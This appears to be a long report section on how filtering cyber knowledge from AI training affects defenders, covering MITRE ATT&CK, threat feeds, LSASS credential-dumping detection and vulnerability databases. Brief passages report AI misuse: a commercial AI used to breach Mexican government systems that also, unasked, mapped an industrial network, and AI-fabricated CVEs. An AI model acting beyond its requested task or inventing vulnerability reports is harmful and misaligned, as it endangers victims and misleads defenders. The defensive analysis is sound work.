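The weaker filter that Chen, Tucker and colleagues tested at Anthropic removed only about a third of what the model knew beyond guessing. A filter may remove nearly all of a model's cyber knowledge or leave most of it in place, and plans for losing that knowledge should account for both possibilities.

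### Filtering smaller pieces

Security text is hard to filter by whole documents. An article on protecting a web server may spend one paragraph on how attackers get in and ten on settings, and discarding the article loses the settings too. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that earlier researchers had noticed the same problem elsewhere. It discusses a finer method, token-level filtering, in which a developer picks out the unwanted words within a document and lets the model learn from the rest.

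This would keep more defensive material in the training data, but a model trained on the filtered article might learn which settings to change without learning what those changes prevent. It could follow a checklist, but it would struggle to tell an administrator whether a server with unusual settings was at risk.

Selective gradient masking (SGTM) keeps text about the unwanted subject in the training data. When the model trains on that text, only a reserved group of weights can change, and the developer deletes those weights afterwards. Its designers wanted it to handle mislabelled text better than filtering does, which would help in cybersecurity, where attack and defence are so hard to separate.

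Filtering can also make refusals less accurate. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* cites two studies from 2025 in which models that had seen less unwanted content were harder to train to refuse correctly. If a developer filtered out cyber text and also trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, the model might therefore be worse at recognising them. Models already refuse some legitimate requests from defenders because they superficially resemble dangerous ones, and filtering could make this more common.

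### Why cyber may differ from biology

Much of the biological knowledge that worries developers consists of facts discovered in a laboratory. A model cannot work out how a particular virus behaves from general knowledge of viruses. Some security facts also cannot be deduced, such as a CVE number, the name researchers gave a piece of malware, or the domain a gang used last month. A filter should remove these facts about as well as it removes facts about viruses.

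But a model that understands programming can work out many attacks, such as the buffer overflow described earlier. It can also test its guesses about software, which a model answering a question about biology cannot do. In the OSS-Fuzz test, a model that has identified a possible flaw can run the program, see whether it crashes, and then try something else. Each attempt gives it information that was not in its training data.

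So the biology results probably overstate how much skill a cyber filter would remove from a strong model that can run code. They may still be a fair guide to how much factual knowledge it would remove. Roland and colleagues offer some support for this. They found that larger models did not make up for missing text, but they did not test whether the models could find a bug.

Filters also miss some of the material they are meant to remove. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* mentions early language models that sometimes produced information that seemed to be absent from their training data. Security text turns up in release notes, bug trackers and comments in source code, so a cyber filter could miss it in many places.

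### Unlearning and tests of knowledge

Before 2026, most evidence on removing cyber knowledge came from unlearning, which researchers usually measured with WMDP-Cyber, the multiple-choice cyber questions in the WMDP set. Several methods brought scores close to chance. These results are now mainly of historical interest, because models as small as the 7-billion-parameter one described earlier knew fairly little about security to begin with, and these questions do not test whether a model can carry out or investigate an attack.

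Amazon tested its Nova Premier model on public question sets covering subjects such as types of vulnerability, secure programming and network forensics. It also used capture-the-flag puzzles, in which the solver breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden piece of text. Nova Premier did clearly better than its predecessor, Nova Pro, on the questions but showed no comparable gain on the puzzles. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025) concludes that more knowledge had not made the model better at real attacks.

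Each model had only one response per puzzle, so the test may have missed some ability, since current models do much of their best work by trial and error. Opus 5's attack skills, by contrast, rose steeply without any training aimed at them. Knowledge of security and skill at attacking can evidently change separately, and a low WMDP-Cyber score would mostly indicate that a model needs a reference library.

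### Facts, exploitation skill, or both

What a substitute has to supply depends on how the developer restricted the model and on the defender's job.

A model like Opus 5 already has most of the older facts. Like any model with a May 2026 knowledge cutoff, it needs newer information, which a database or threat report can provide. In July it lacked the skill to turn a flaw into a finished exploit, which no catalogue entry can supply. Incident responders can usually do without that skill, but penetration testers need a ready-made exploit, a colleague who can write one, or a stronger model.

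An incident responder using a filtered model would first have to supply the names, traces and habits of known attackers, and a way to find the right entry, since the model might not recognise what it was looking at. The model might also guess. Anthropic found a surprising number of cases in which Opus 5 answered confidently while unsure, and a model with a large gap in its knowledge would have more occasions to do so. A responder could lose hours to an invented explanation of an alert, so each factual answer should come with a record that a person can check.

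A filtered model could probably still help a malware analyst follow what a piece of code does, because that takes programming knowledge. It would be less likely to know that the code resembles something a particular group used last year, or that a strange delay is a common trick for outlasting a sandbox. Reference material can fill that gap if somebody has already described the trick.

Penetration testers would need both facts and exploitation skill. The largest unknown here is how much of that skill a strong model could rebuild from programming alone. Opus 5 doesn't show this, because it had the benefit of everything security researchers have published.

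## Attack catalogues and vendor threat reports

Incident responders can use ATT&CK to look up how known attackers behave, and MITRE (2019), the American non-profit that runs it, lets anyone use it for free. Defenders mostly get traces and finer detail from security vendors, which publish reports and sell feeds of indicators.

### How ATT&CK is organised

The broadest entries are tactics, the goals an attacker pursues during an intrusion. One tactic, Credential Access, means getting passwords and other login secrets. Each tactic contains techniques for achieving it, and many techniques have narrower sub-techniques. The technique OS Credential Dumping, for example, means copying login secrets out of the operating system. Its sub-technique LSASS Memory means reading them from the memory of LSASS, the Windows program that checks logins.

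Entries also list procedure examples, short notes on who has used a technique and how. The LSASS page, MITRE's *OS Credential Dumping* (2020), includes the 2016 attack on Ukraine's power grid, in which the group Sandworm Team used the tool Mimikatz to capture login details.

Groups, software and campaigns (sets of related intrusions) have their own pages, which link to the techniques involved. A responder can follow these links from a technique to a group, and then to the group's other techniques, to decide where to look next. The links are weak evidence of who the intruder is, though, because many groups share techniques such as reading LSASS memory.

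In October 2025, MITRE replaced the detection notes in ATT&CK with detection strategies and analytics, according to its *Updates* (2025) for version 18. SecurityWeek's *MITRE Unveils ATT&CK v18 With Updates to Detections, Mobile, ICS* (2025) explains that a detection strategy is a general approach to spotting a technique, while an analytic applies it to a particular platform. Analytics also list the log events a defender needs to collect. For example, MITRE's *Credential Dumping via Sensitive Memory and Registry Access Correlation* (2025) is a strategy with three analytics. The first looks for programs, other than trusted security tools, that touch LSASS memory or the part of the Windows Registry that holds password data.

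The current version of ATT&CK, version 20, came out on 13 October 2026. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) lists 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques for Enterprise, the part that covers company systems. Two smaller parts, for mobile phones and industrial control systems, have 78 techniques each. Altogether, the catalogue describes 182 groups, 971 pieces of software and 61 campaigns.

### Delays and gaps

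Many of version 20's additions involve AI. *MITRE ATT&CK v20公開、AI悪用・MFA回避の攻撃手法を追加* (三村, 2026) mentions prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that a model will read, and the theft of data through AI agents. Another new entry covers the theft of app-specific passwords, which let an attacker log in without the usual second check. MITRE also added entries for campaigns against more than 30 American water utilities and against the Mexican government.

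MITRE adds only behaviour that someone has seen in a real attack. This keeps speculation out of the catalogue, but the first victims of a new method will find nothing about it there.

The Mexican campaign gives an idea of the delay. The attacker used commercial AI to break into 11 government organisations and a city's water utility. *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications*, a report by the industrial security company Dragos, dates the intrusions to between December 2025 and February 2026. Small Wars Journal (2026) discussed the report on 12 May, five months before the campaign appeared in ATT&CK.

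Some techniques take longer to be added to ATT&CK. The *Enterprise ATT&CK Changelog*, from MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense, shows that an entry on attackers querying public AI services was added in April 2026. The entry cites a Microsoft report from February 2024, which MITRE had retrieved within a month of publication. The delay may partly have been an editorial choice, since a related entry covers attackers obtaining AI tools. An entry on hiding malicious code in invisible characters, added at the same time, cites articles from early 2025.

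These delays matter more when attackers change their methods quickly. The table shows how Enterprise ATT&CK has grown. Its middle column comes from MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for version 19.

| Enterprise ATT&CK | Version 18, October 2025 | Version 19, April 2026 | Version 20, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tactics | 14 | 15 | 15 |
| Techniques | 216 | 222 | 227 |
| Sub-techniques | 475 | 475 | 479 |
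| Groups | 172 | 174 | 178 |
| Software | 784 | 821 | 842 |
| Campaigns | 52 | 56 | 57 |
| Analytics | 1,739 | 1,758 | 1,770 |

The number of techniques rose by 11 in a year, while the number of pieces of software rose by 58. A year-old copy would therefore still include most of what a defender sees, but it would lack dozens of newer tools. This is consistent with Hutchins's view that attackers mostly reuse old methods, but it is not strong support because the counts also depend on how MITRE merges and splits entries.

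Detection advice for industrial systems changed much faster, from 96 analytics in version 19 to 302 in version 20. A water plant operator would therefore gain more from updating than an ordinary office would.

ATT&CK also leaves out many known attackers. *Kitten or Panda?* (2025) compared it with Malpedia, a public library of malware and the groups that use it. Malpedia had 5.2 times as many groups and 4.2 times as much software. The two shared only 522 report links, or 3.2 percent of all the links in either. According to the study, part of the reason may be that MITRE accepts contributions only from selected organisations. A responder who cannot find a group in ATT&CK should therefore look elsewhere before concluding that the group is new.

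### From a log line to a detection rule

In the earlier example, an incident responder saw a service account read the memory where Windows keeps passwords. The evidence might be a line like this:

`Event 10 | Source: C:\Windows\Temp\updater.exe | Target: C:\Windows\System32\lsass.exe | GrantedAccess: 0x1010`

Sysmon, a free Microsoft tool that adds detail to Windows logs, records event 10 when one program opens another's memory. The last field is a sum of permissions in hexadecimal. Here 0x10 lets the program read the other program's memory, and 0x1000 lets it look up basic information about that program.

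In this case, the responder can easily find the technique by searching ATT&CK for "lsass", which leads to LSASS Memory (T1003.001). From there, the responder can go to MITRE's *Detection of Credential Dumping from LSASS Memory via Access and Dump Sequence* (2025). Its analytic detects an unusual program that requests full access to LSASS and then dumps the memory, creates a file or changes the Registry, and lists the log events that would show each step.

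MITRE leaves five settings for the defender to fill in:

- the access value that should trigger an alert;
- the time allowed between opening LSASS and the next step, for example five minutes;
- the legitimate programs to ignore, such as antivirus software;
- the folders where a memory dump might appear;
- the command patterns that common dumping tools use.

MITRE's suggested access value, 0x1F0FFF, means full access, so a rule that accepted only that value would miss `updater.exe`, which requested much less. The published rule in Splunk's *Detect Credential Dumping through LSASS access* looks for values that combine permission to read memory with permission to query the program, such as 0x1010. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *LSASS Memory* also recommends using the access value field, because it varies little between attacks and helps separate malicious programs from harmless ones.

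The responder could now write a one-sentence rule to raise an alert when any program outside an approved list opens LSASS with permission to read its memory. A model without offensive knowledge could probably turn that sentence into a working query, since the catalogue supplies the event number and field names and the rest is ordinary programming.

The approved list is the first part that requires judgement, because MITRE cannot know which security products a company runs, or whether its IT department has a misbehaving tool called `updater.exe`. *The Detection Gap*, a series for security practitioners, points out that an attacker can dump LSASS with a signed component that comes with Windows. The dump may look unremarkable, but defenders can recognise it by which program requested access and how.

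The responder would then want to know who put the file in the temporary folder, and whether any account logged in at the time has since appeared on another machine. If one has, someone must decide whether to disconnect a server that the business needs in the morning. A model with extensive knowledge of attacks would also lack these local facts, so leaving offensive material out of training reduces a model's usefulness here less than one might expect.

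### What it means to cover a technique

Many security teams also use ATT&CK as a checklist. They colour in every technique they have a detection rule for and look for the ones left blank.

Virkud, Inam and colleagues tested how much such a chart reveals in *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?*. In October 2022 they collected the detection rules of three commercial products that watch computers for signs of attack, and compared the rules' labels with the 191 techniques then in the Enterprise catalogue. They repeated the comparison with only the rules that the vendors rated highly for severity, which reflects the damage an attack could do, or for risk, which also accounts for how likely the alert is to be real.

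| | Carbon Black | Splunk | Elastic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules with ATT&CK labels | 867 | 911 | 473 |
| Techniques with at least one rule | 55% | 52% | 48% |
| Techniques with a high-severity rule | 46% | no score | 26% |
| Techniques with a high-risk rule | no score | 25% | 26% |

About half of Splunk's and Elastic's apparent coverage came from rules that a busy analyst might never look at. Sigma, a crowdsourced collection, reached 79 percent, but its coverage also fell when the researchers removed the less critical rules.

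None of the three products had a rule for 53 of the techniques. Virkud and colleagues read the descriptions of these techniques and found that 21 had no effective method of detection, which MITRE acknowledged for 14 of them. Others happen outside the computers that these products monitor, such as when an attacker studies a company's staff on social media. Full coverage is therefore not a sensible target, and a vendor that claimed it would probably be counting some poor rules.

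The rules in the study are now four years old, but recent work at MITRE found a similar problem. Feffer (2026) notes in *Beyond the Heatmap* that intruders can carry out one technique in several quite different ways. For example, they can create a Windows scheduled task with PowerShell, with the command `schtasks.exe`, with an XML file or by editing the Registry directly. A rule that detects only the command would miss the Registry edit, yet the chart would still show the technique as covered.

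Feffer's team calls each of these ways an implementation and counts how many a set of rules can detect. Rules that detect two out of eight score 2/8. The researchers built their list from ATT&CK's descriptions and Atomic Red Team, a public set of small tests that imitate attacks, and used a language model to sort the material. Their free calculator also scores how hard each rule is to evade and how well it separates attacks from normal activity. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Blog Posts* describe a case study of the hacking group Volt Typhoon in which high technique coverage hid gaps of this kind.

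An empty space on the chart reliably shows that a team has no labelled rule for a technique, but a filled space is less informative because it could mean anything from one easily avoided rule to thorough protection.

Testing products with simulated attacks gives better evidence, but fewer vendors now take part in MITRE's tests. Poireault (2026) reports in *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Turn to New UK Testing Program* that participation fell from 30 vendors in 2023 to 19 in 2024 and 11 in 2025. Charles Clancy, MITRE's chief technology officer, conceded that the 2025 test may have been too hard. Several large vendors have joined a British programme, PIVOT, which follows each simulated attack from start to finish and records where the product stopped it. Its results are due in January 2027.

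### Keeping up with new versions

Changes to the catalogue can create a lot of work, as version 19 did. Until April 2026, the Defense Evasion tactic covered both hiding from security tools and switching them off. MITRE split it into Stealth, for hiding, and Defense Impairment, for disabling or breaking defences.

According to Elastic's *Remap detection rules to MITRE ATT&CK v19*, Elastic updated the rules it supplies, but customers had to correct their own by hand. MITRE merged the technique Impair Defenses and two of its sub-techniques into a new technique called Disable or Modify Tools, and gave the remaining sub-techniques new identifiers. For other rules under the old tactic, customers had to decide whether the behaviour was mainly about hiding or about disabling something. A few techniques moved to other tactics altogether.

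This affected a busy part of the catalogue, since Virkud and colleagues had found Impair Defenses among the ten techniques with the most rules.

MITRE also gave Stealth the identifier that Defense Evasion used to have, TA0005. Elastic stores a copy of the label with each alert, so alerts from before the change keep the old meaning. A manager who searches for TA0005 over the past year will get alerts with both meanings and could easily misread the mixture as a trend.

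A language model that learned ATT&CK before April 2026 would also explain TA0005 incorrectly unless it could consult the current version, so a filtered model with an up-to-date copy could give a better answer.

### Vendor reports and paid feeds

A good vendor report describes one attack in far more detail than ATT&CK does. Dragos, for example, reports that the AI used against the Mexican water utility identified a neighbouring industrial network, although the attacker had not asked it about industrial systems. That detail could matter a lot to another utility deciding how to separate its office computers from its pumps.

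Feeds deliver indicators of compromise in a form that software can use. A company can load a list of malicious domains into its firewall and block them without anyone reading a report. This works well when the attacker reuses a domain and the vendor has already seen it, so a feed's usefulness depends mainly on how much its vendor sees.

Vendors' lists of threat indicators have little in common. *Software Updates Strategies* (2022) summarises two of the main studies. In 2019 Li and colleagues compared public and private feeds by size, speed, accuracy and coverage, and found that most feeds shared no indicators and that many entries were false alarms. In 2020 Bouwman and colleagues compared the indicators that two paid services supplied for 22 hacking groups both vendors claimed to track, and found very little overlap. *A Case-Control Measurement Study of OSINT Source Effectiveness for Critical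 Infrastructure Defense* (2026) puts the overlap at 2.5 to 4.0 percent.

If each vendor saw a random half of the servers a group uses, about half of each vendor's list would also appear on the other's. With an overlap of a few percent, both vendors probably see only a small part of the group's activity, or they are using one name for different operations. Either way, a domain's absence from a paid feed is poor evidence that it is safe.

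The 2026 study instead takes the low overlap as a sign that paid feeds would add little to the sources it measured, although it did not test any paid feeds. This does not follow, because a buyer of two lists with almost nothing in common would get nearly twice as many indicators. Overlap does not show whether the extra indicators would stop any attacks.

More usefully, the study itself measured the coverage defenders gain from research that large vendors publish openly, such as blogs, advisories and threat reports. When this was the first kind of source a defender used, it added 29.6 percentage points of coverage. Among other sources, the best starting point was US-CERT, the American government's alert service, at 27.8 percent. So a company that cannot afford a paid feed can still get a good deal of coverage from free vendor research.

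Buying more feeds has drawbacks too. *You Can Tell a Cybercriminal by the Company they Keep* (2023) cites a study in which defenders used 7.7 providers on average, and notes that not everyone can afford the fees. It also warns that so many indicators produce an overwhelming number of false alarms, and dismissing these leaves analysts less time for real threats.

Indicators also often arrive late. *Investigating the Temporal Dynamics of Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2024) traced when providers published indicators for six vulnerabilities. In several cases, providers published few at first, then a surge, then a slow trickle. Organisations attacked in the first phase would have had little to search for. Six vulnerabilities are too few to show how common this pattern is.

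Some indicators appear on social media before they reach the feeds. *TIBlender* (2026) presents a system that collects these indicators from posts in several languages, and compares a month of its results with six public feeds. Each feed lacked between 83.0 and 99.6 percent of the system's indicators, partly because some feeds cover only one kind of threat, such as phishing sites. Of the 1,126 indicators that also appeared in a feed, the system found 18.7 percent first. The public feeds were at least as quick for the rest, so social media is a useful supplement to them but a poor replacement.

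A defender also needs logs that record the type of indicator being searched for. An instructor's account published by SANS, a security training organisation, describes an analyst who searched web proxy logs for the hashes of malicious files. Those logs do not contain file hashes, so the search could not have found anything. An inexperienced analyst might easily take the empty result as evidence that the files were absent.

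Even an accurate indicator may not stay useful. Feffer points out that attackers can easily change a file name or hash, while some of the actions a technique requires are much harder to avoid. An intruder can rename `updater.exe` in a second, but any program that steals passwords from LSASS memory still has to access that memory.

### Turning a report into techniques

Threat reports are mostly prose, so someone has to identify the techniques they describe before a team can compare those techniques with its own rules. *Beyond Single Reports* (2026) describes doing this by hand as slow and error-prone, and tests how well software can do it. The best method had an F1 score of 72.5 percent on single reports. F1 combines the share of techniques the software finds with the share of its answers that are correct. If the two shares were equal, the software would miss more than a quarter of the techniques,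 and the same share of its answers would be wrong.

ATT&CK links techniques to protective measures, so a team that overlooks a technique may also overlook the measure that would have stopped it. The researchers suggest combining several reports on the same campaign, because one report may describe clearly what another mentions only indirectly.

Even a correct label may not be precise enough. *CTI2TTP* (2026) used GPT-4o as one of its baselines and told it to name only the main technique, without sub-techniques. The correct answer for our log line would then be OS Credential Dumping, which covers several ways of stealing passwords. Each leaves different traces, so a defender would still not know which logs to search.

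Newer models can look things up as they work. *CTI-REALM* (2026), a benchmark from Microsoft, tests whether agents can produce a working detection rule from threat reports and a database of logs from real attacks. The agents can read ATT&CK entries, search existing Sigma rules and query the logs. Microsoft says the aim is to measure "operationalization, not recall".

The benchmark compares the techniques the agent identifies with a list of correct ones and checks whether its query finds the right log entries. A second model, GPT-5-Mini, judges how well the agent analysed the report and wrote the rule. Three quarters of the mark for the rule depends on how specific it is and a quarter on correct syntax. These tasks are much closer to a defender's job than answering questions about ATT&CK, because a rule with the correct label may still detect nothing.

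In CTI-REALM, the agent retrieves ATT&CK entries by identifier, such as T1003.001. If a report doesn't give the identifier, a model trained on a lot of security text can often guess it, but a model without that training would have to search the Sigma rules by keyword and work back to the technique. A search tool that accepted plain descriptions of behaviour would help a filtered model more than a larger catalogue would.

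### What a label leaves out

ATT&CK's greatest strength is that it lets people in different organisations use the same name for the same behaviour. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) applied it to a year of attacks in which people had misused AI, and Anthropic shared some of the results with Verizon for its annual report on data breaches. Without common names, each company would have had to translate the other's descriptions.

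People do not always choose the same name, however. Virkud and colleagues found 37 threats, such as particular malware families or vulnerabilities, for which at least two of the three products had dedicated rules. The vendors often gave these rules different technique labels, and both choices could be valid. Two analysts using different products might therefore reach different conclusions about one attack. Analysts can share findings more safely by including the log line or a description of the behaviour along with the label.

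Entries also vary in how much practical detail they give. The entry on disabling Windows event logs gives the commands and Registry settings that attackers have used, which a defender could turn directly into a rule. The LSASS entry records only that the attackers in Poland tried to dump credentials. Someone who needs to know how would have to read the original reports or examine the malware.

Responders can learn even less from a label about what an attacker wants. An administrator and an intruder may create a scheduled task in the same way, and the technique is the same whether the intruder plans to steal files or shut down a water plant. Guru and colleagues also question the common assumption that the number of techniques attackers use shows how dangerous they are. A responder who has matched every event to ATT&CK may still not know which machine the intruder is trying to reach.

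## Vulnerability databases

ATT&CK describes how intruders behave, but an administrator deciding what to patch needs a list of flaws in particular products, which vulnerability databases supply. Their records are public, free and newer than a model's training data, so they seem the easiest replacement for its memory, but the databases are hard to run well. *VDB Woes* (Jericho, 2026) reports that users complain mostly about slow additions, conflicting information and missing flaws, and that analysis takes more and more of a database team's time.

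### From a report to a usable record

Suppose a researcher discovers that anyone on the internet can make DocShare 4.2, an invented file-sharing server, run their commands by sending it a request. She reports the flaw to a CVE Numbering Authority, an organisation authorised to issue CVE identifiers for a certain range of products. This is often the company that makes the software. *Never Emitted* counted 543 such authorities in August 2026.

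The authority assigns an identifier, which at first has the status "Reserved" (*GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization*, 2026). It later publishes the record with a short description and links to further information. It may also add a severity score and the affected versions, but many authorities leave some of this out.

The record then passes to the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs. Its analysts enrich the record by adding:

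- a severity score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS);
- a code for the type of weakness, such as CWE-78 for a flaw that lets an attacker run operating system commands;
- a machine-readable name for each affected product, such as `cpe:2.3:a:examplesoft:docshare:4.2:*:*:*:*:*:*:*`.

CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, adds an assessment of whether anyone is exploiting the flaw and whether an attacker could automate the attack. If CISA has evidence of real attacks, it puts the flaw in its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the chance that someone will exploit the flaw in the next 30 days. FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, publishes updated estimates daily.

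### What the scores measure

CVSS version 3.1 combines eight judgements about a flaw. Three concern the damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability, and four concern how easily an attacker can reach and use the flaw. The eighth, scope, records whether the damage spreads beyond the vulnerable component. When it does not, the formulas are:

- Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)]
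- Exploitability = 8.22 × attack vector × attack complexity × privileges required × user interaction

The DocShare flaw gives an attacker full control, so C, I and A each get the highest value, 0.56, and impact comes to 5.87. The attack works over the internet (0.85), is simple (0.77), and needs neither an account (0.85) nor any action by a victim (0.85), so exploitability is 3.89. The total is 9.76, which CVSS rounds up to 9.8, or "critical". If a victim had to click a link first, the last value would fall to 0.62 and the score to 8.8, or "high". One judgement can therefore change a flaw's category, which many companies use to set patching deadlines.

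CVSS measures how bad an attack could be, whereas EPSS estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw within a month. *CAPE* (2026) gives two examples from a scan of OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. One flaw had a CVSS score of 8.2 and an EPSS score of 0.02292, or about a 2.3 percent chance of exploitation. This EPSS score ranked above those of about 80 percent of all scored flaws. The other flaw had a CVSS score of 9.8, but its EPSS score ranked above only 66 percent. An administrator who sorted by severity would patch the second flaw before the first, although attackers were more likely to exploit the first.

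CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue lists flaws without ranking them. CISA adds a flaw only after it has evidence that attackers have exploited it, so the entry comes too late for the first victims, but it gives everyone else the simplest reason to patch immediately.

### NIST's cutback

NIST used to try to enrich every CVE. A backlog built up in early 2024, and NIST never cleared it. *Two Months In* (Bos, 2026) attributes the backlog to contract delays and staffing problems.

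On 15 April 2026, NIST (2026) reported that CVE submissions had risen 263 percent between 2020 and 2025. It enriched nearly 42,000 CVEs in 2025, 45 percent more than in any previous year but still several thousand fewer than the year's new records. Harold Booth, a NIST computer scientist, told a conference that "our ability to keep up is just not there", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026).

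NIST now gives priority to flaws that are in the KEV catalogue, or that affect either software the federal government uses or critical software as defined under Executive Order 14028. eSecurity Planet's *NIST Scales Back Vulnerability Scoring in 2026 as CVE Volume Surges* (2026) explains that other CVEs still appear in the NVD but rely mainly on information from the numbering authority. NIST also moved unenriched records from before March 2026 to a "Not Scheduled" category. This backlog contained nothing from the KEV catalogue, because NIST had always enriched those flaws first.

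NIST has also changed how it treats the records it does handle. It no longer routinely calculates its own severity score if the numbering authority has provided one, and it now reanalyses a modified record only when it knows that the change materially affects the enrichment.

NIST reasons that the remaining flaws pose less systemic risk. That may be true for the country as a whole, but one of these flaws could still do serious harm to a particular organisation. A flaw in appointment software that 30 clinics use is unlikely to meet any of the criteria, yet it could shut down all 30. NIST concedes that it may miss some high-impact flaws and lets users request enrichment by email, but a clinic would have to know about the flaw before it could ask.

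Bos counted what happened to the CVEs published in the first two months of the new policy:

| CVEs published 15 April to 15 June 2026 | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All, excluding rejected records | 13,441 | 100% |
| Not scheduled for enrichment | 5,099 | 38% |
| Selected, but still waiting for analysis | 1,583 | 12% |
| Analysis complete | 6,759 | 50% |
| With a severity score from NIST | 2,645 | 20% |

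Bos's company sells enriched vulnerability data to people who find the NVD inadequate, so it benefits from unfavorable findings about the NVD, but anyone can recount the figures from public records. The share of vulnerabilities with a NIST score is low partly because NIST now deliberately omits scores that would duplicate an existing one.

For large companies' products, the missing data often appears later. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) looked at CVEs linked to Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gives selected organisations a strong model for finding flaws. Of those published after the project expanded in June, 71 percent had product names in the NVD on 10 September and 93 percent on 28 October.

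*GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization* reports that the NVD marked 94,568 of its 332,207 CVEs as "Deferred" in February 2026. NIST has since moved the CVEs it deferred in 2025 to a category called "Modified After Enrichment", so many of these records had product names and scores that were out of date rather than missing.

The workload has kept growing. *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* (Starks, 2026) reports more than 67,000 new CVEs by mid-September, and *CISA's CVE program shake-up* (O'Flaherty, 2026) cites a forecast of 96,000 for the whole year. The total had passed 100,000 by 18 November, according to *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026). Either the weekly number of new CVEs roughly doubled in the autumn or the counts include different things. At its 2025 pace, NIST could enrich fewer than half of the 100,000.

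### What a scanner sees when product data is missing

A vulnerability scanner lists the software on each machine and searches for matching records. Most scanners use the NVD's copy of the records rather than the CVE program's own, according to *Never Emitted* (2026). Suppose one finds DocShare 4.2 on a server:

| What the NVD record contains | What the scanner reports |
|---|---|
| Product name and severity score | DocShare 4.2 has a critical flaw, 9.8 |
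| Product name only | DocShare 4.2 has a flaw of unknown severity |
| Severity score only | Nothing |

The last result is the most dangerous because the server looks exactly like a patched one, so the administrator has no reason to look further. In the two months Bos studied, NIST added product names to 6,755 of the CVEs it had selected. If it added none to the unscheduled ones, a scanner that relied only on NIST's names would have missed half of all new flaws.

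Many scanners have other sources, so the real share is probably lower. But numbering authorities do not reliably supply the missing data. Tom Alrich told Starks that "a huge and growing percentage" of new CVE records contain no machine-readable software identifier, though Starks's article does not give the percentage. Alrich has a stake in the subject because he leads a group working on another naming system.

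A language model could help here without knowing much about attacks. The written description of the flaw still includes a phrase like "DocShare before version 4.3", and matching it against a list of installed software takes careful reading and some knowledge of how companies name their products. A filtered model should be nearly as good at this as an unfiltered one. It would struggle more with hidden components, for example if another company had built DocShare into its own product under a different name.

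Neither a scanner nor a filtered model can easily tell whether a flaw listed in a vulnerability database is real. *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security company JFrog examined 55 CVEs from a single GitHub repository and found that AI had invented 54 of them. The invented CVEs still reached the NVD, and one received the maximum severity score of 10. Someone has to read the program's code or try to reproduce the attack to expose a fake record, which takes some of the skill that filtered models may lack.

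### Other sources for the missing data

The numbering authority's own score is the most obvious substitute for NIST's, and often the only one. The people who assign it may know the product well, but the 543 numbering authorities differ in skill and in their reasons for wanting a flaw to look serious or trivial. Bos argues that this is why people valued NIST's independent scores. FedRAMP, the US government's approval scheme for cloud services, tells providers to use NIST's score.

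CISA's additions are most useful for deciding what to patch first, because they concern exploitation. They appear in the CVE record, so a team can get them without waiting for the NVD.

For open-source software, the GitHub Advisory Database is a good alternative. GitHub's staff review the advisories, and the company publishes them in the OSV format, which identifies a package by the name and version that programmers use to install it. A tool can therefore check a project's list of packages without using NIST's product names. The database will not help with DocShare, which is commercial, and its coverage of open-source software has gaps. For example, *CAPE* found no OSV record for the flaw with the score of 8.2, which was in the open-source web development tool Vite.

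The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, launched a vulnerability database in 2025, and *The Distributed Open-Source Vulnerability Ecosystem* (2026) also refers to national databases in Japan and China. These databases make defenders less dependent on the United States, but a second database helps only if its staff analyse flaws themselves, because copying a CVE record that lacks detail does not add any.

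Commercial feeds include the product names, scores and evidence of exploitation that the free records lack. They are the most convenient option for a company that can pay, and Bos's employer advertises that customers can keep their existing connection to the NVD. Anyone who combines several sources must remove duplicates, as *CAPE* does before scoring, because the same flaw may have separate CVE, GitHub and OSV numbers.

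Software could also do the enrichment. *Predicting CVSS and CWE from CVE Descriptions with Fine-Tuned Small Language Models* (2026) trains small models to predict the severity score and weakness type from the description alone, and tests them on newer CVEs than those they were trained on. NIST is also interested in automation. Poireault (2026) reports in *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization* that the agency asked in August for ideas on adapting the database to AI-powered research. How well such models can do depends on whether people agree on the correct score and weakness type.

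### How often the scores disagree

The NVD and CVE numbering authorities often score the same vulnerability differently. *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities* (Zhang, Massacci and Zhang, 2026) compared 43,997 CVEs scored by both and found disagreement on 26,931 of them, or 61 percent.

This overstates the problem somewhat, because the comparison excludes flaws for which the NVD published no score of its own. NVD analysts said that users might take a missing score as agreement. Counting those cases as agreement would lower the share to about 37 percent. Zhang and colleagues also found that agreement has improved since 2025.

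For example, the NVD and Wordfence, a security company that issues CVEs for WordPress plugins, disagreed about whether CVE-2023-7063 required the victim to do anything for the attack to work. As in the DocShare example, that disagreement was enough to change the severity category.

Some authorities differ from the NVD much more than others. VulDB, a vulnerability database that also issues CVEs, typically disagreed on three of the eight judgements. When software vendors disagreed with the NVD, they tended to score about 1.2 points higher after Zhang and colleagues allowed for other factors, even though companies might be expected to play down flaws in their own products. Security researchers tended to score about 1.1 points lower than the NVD.

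Not all of these differences are mistakes. A Linux distributor may switch on a protection that makes a flaw harder to exploit, so a lower score is correct for its customers. NVD analysts may have to assume the worst when a description leaves out an important detail.

Short descriptions are a serious obstacle to automatic scoring. Zhang and colleagues grouped Microsoft's CVEs that had the same description, weakness type and affected product. In 75 of the 159 groups, Microsoft gave different severity judgements. It may have had good reasons for each, but those reasons are not available to a model that reads only the description. Zhang and colleagues also found that a model trained on one organisation's scores could lose up to 40 percent in accuracy on another's. The model may have learned how cautious the first organisation is as much as how severe the flaws are.

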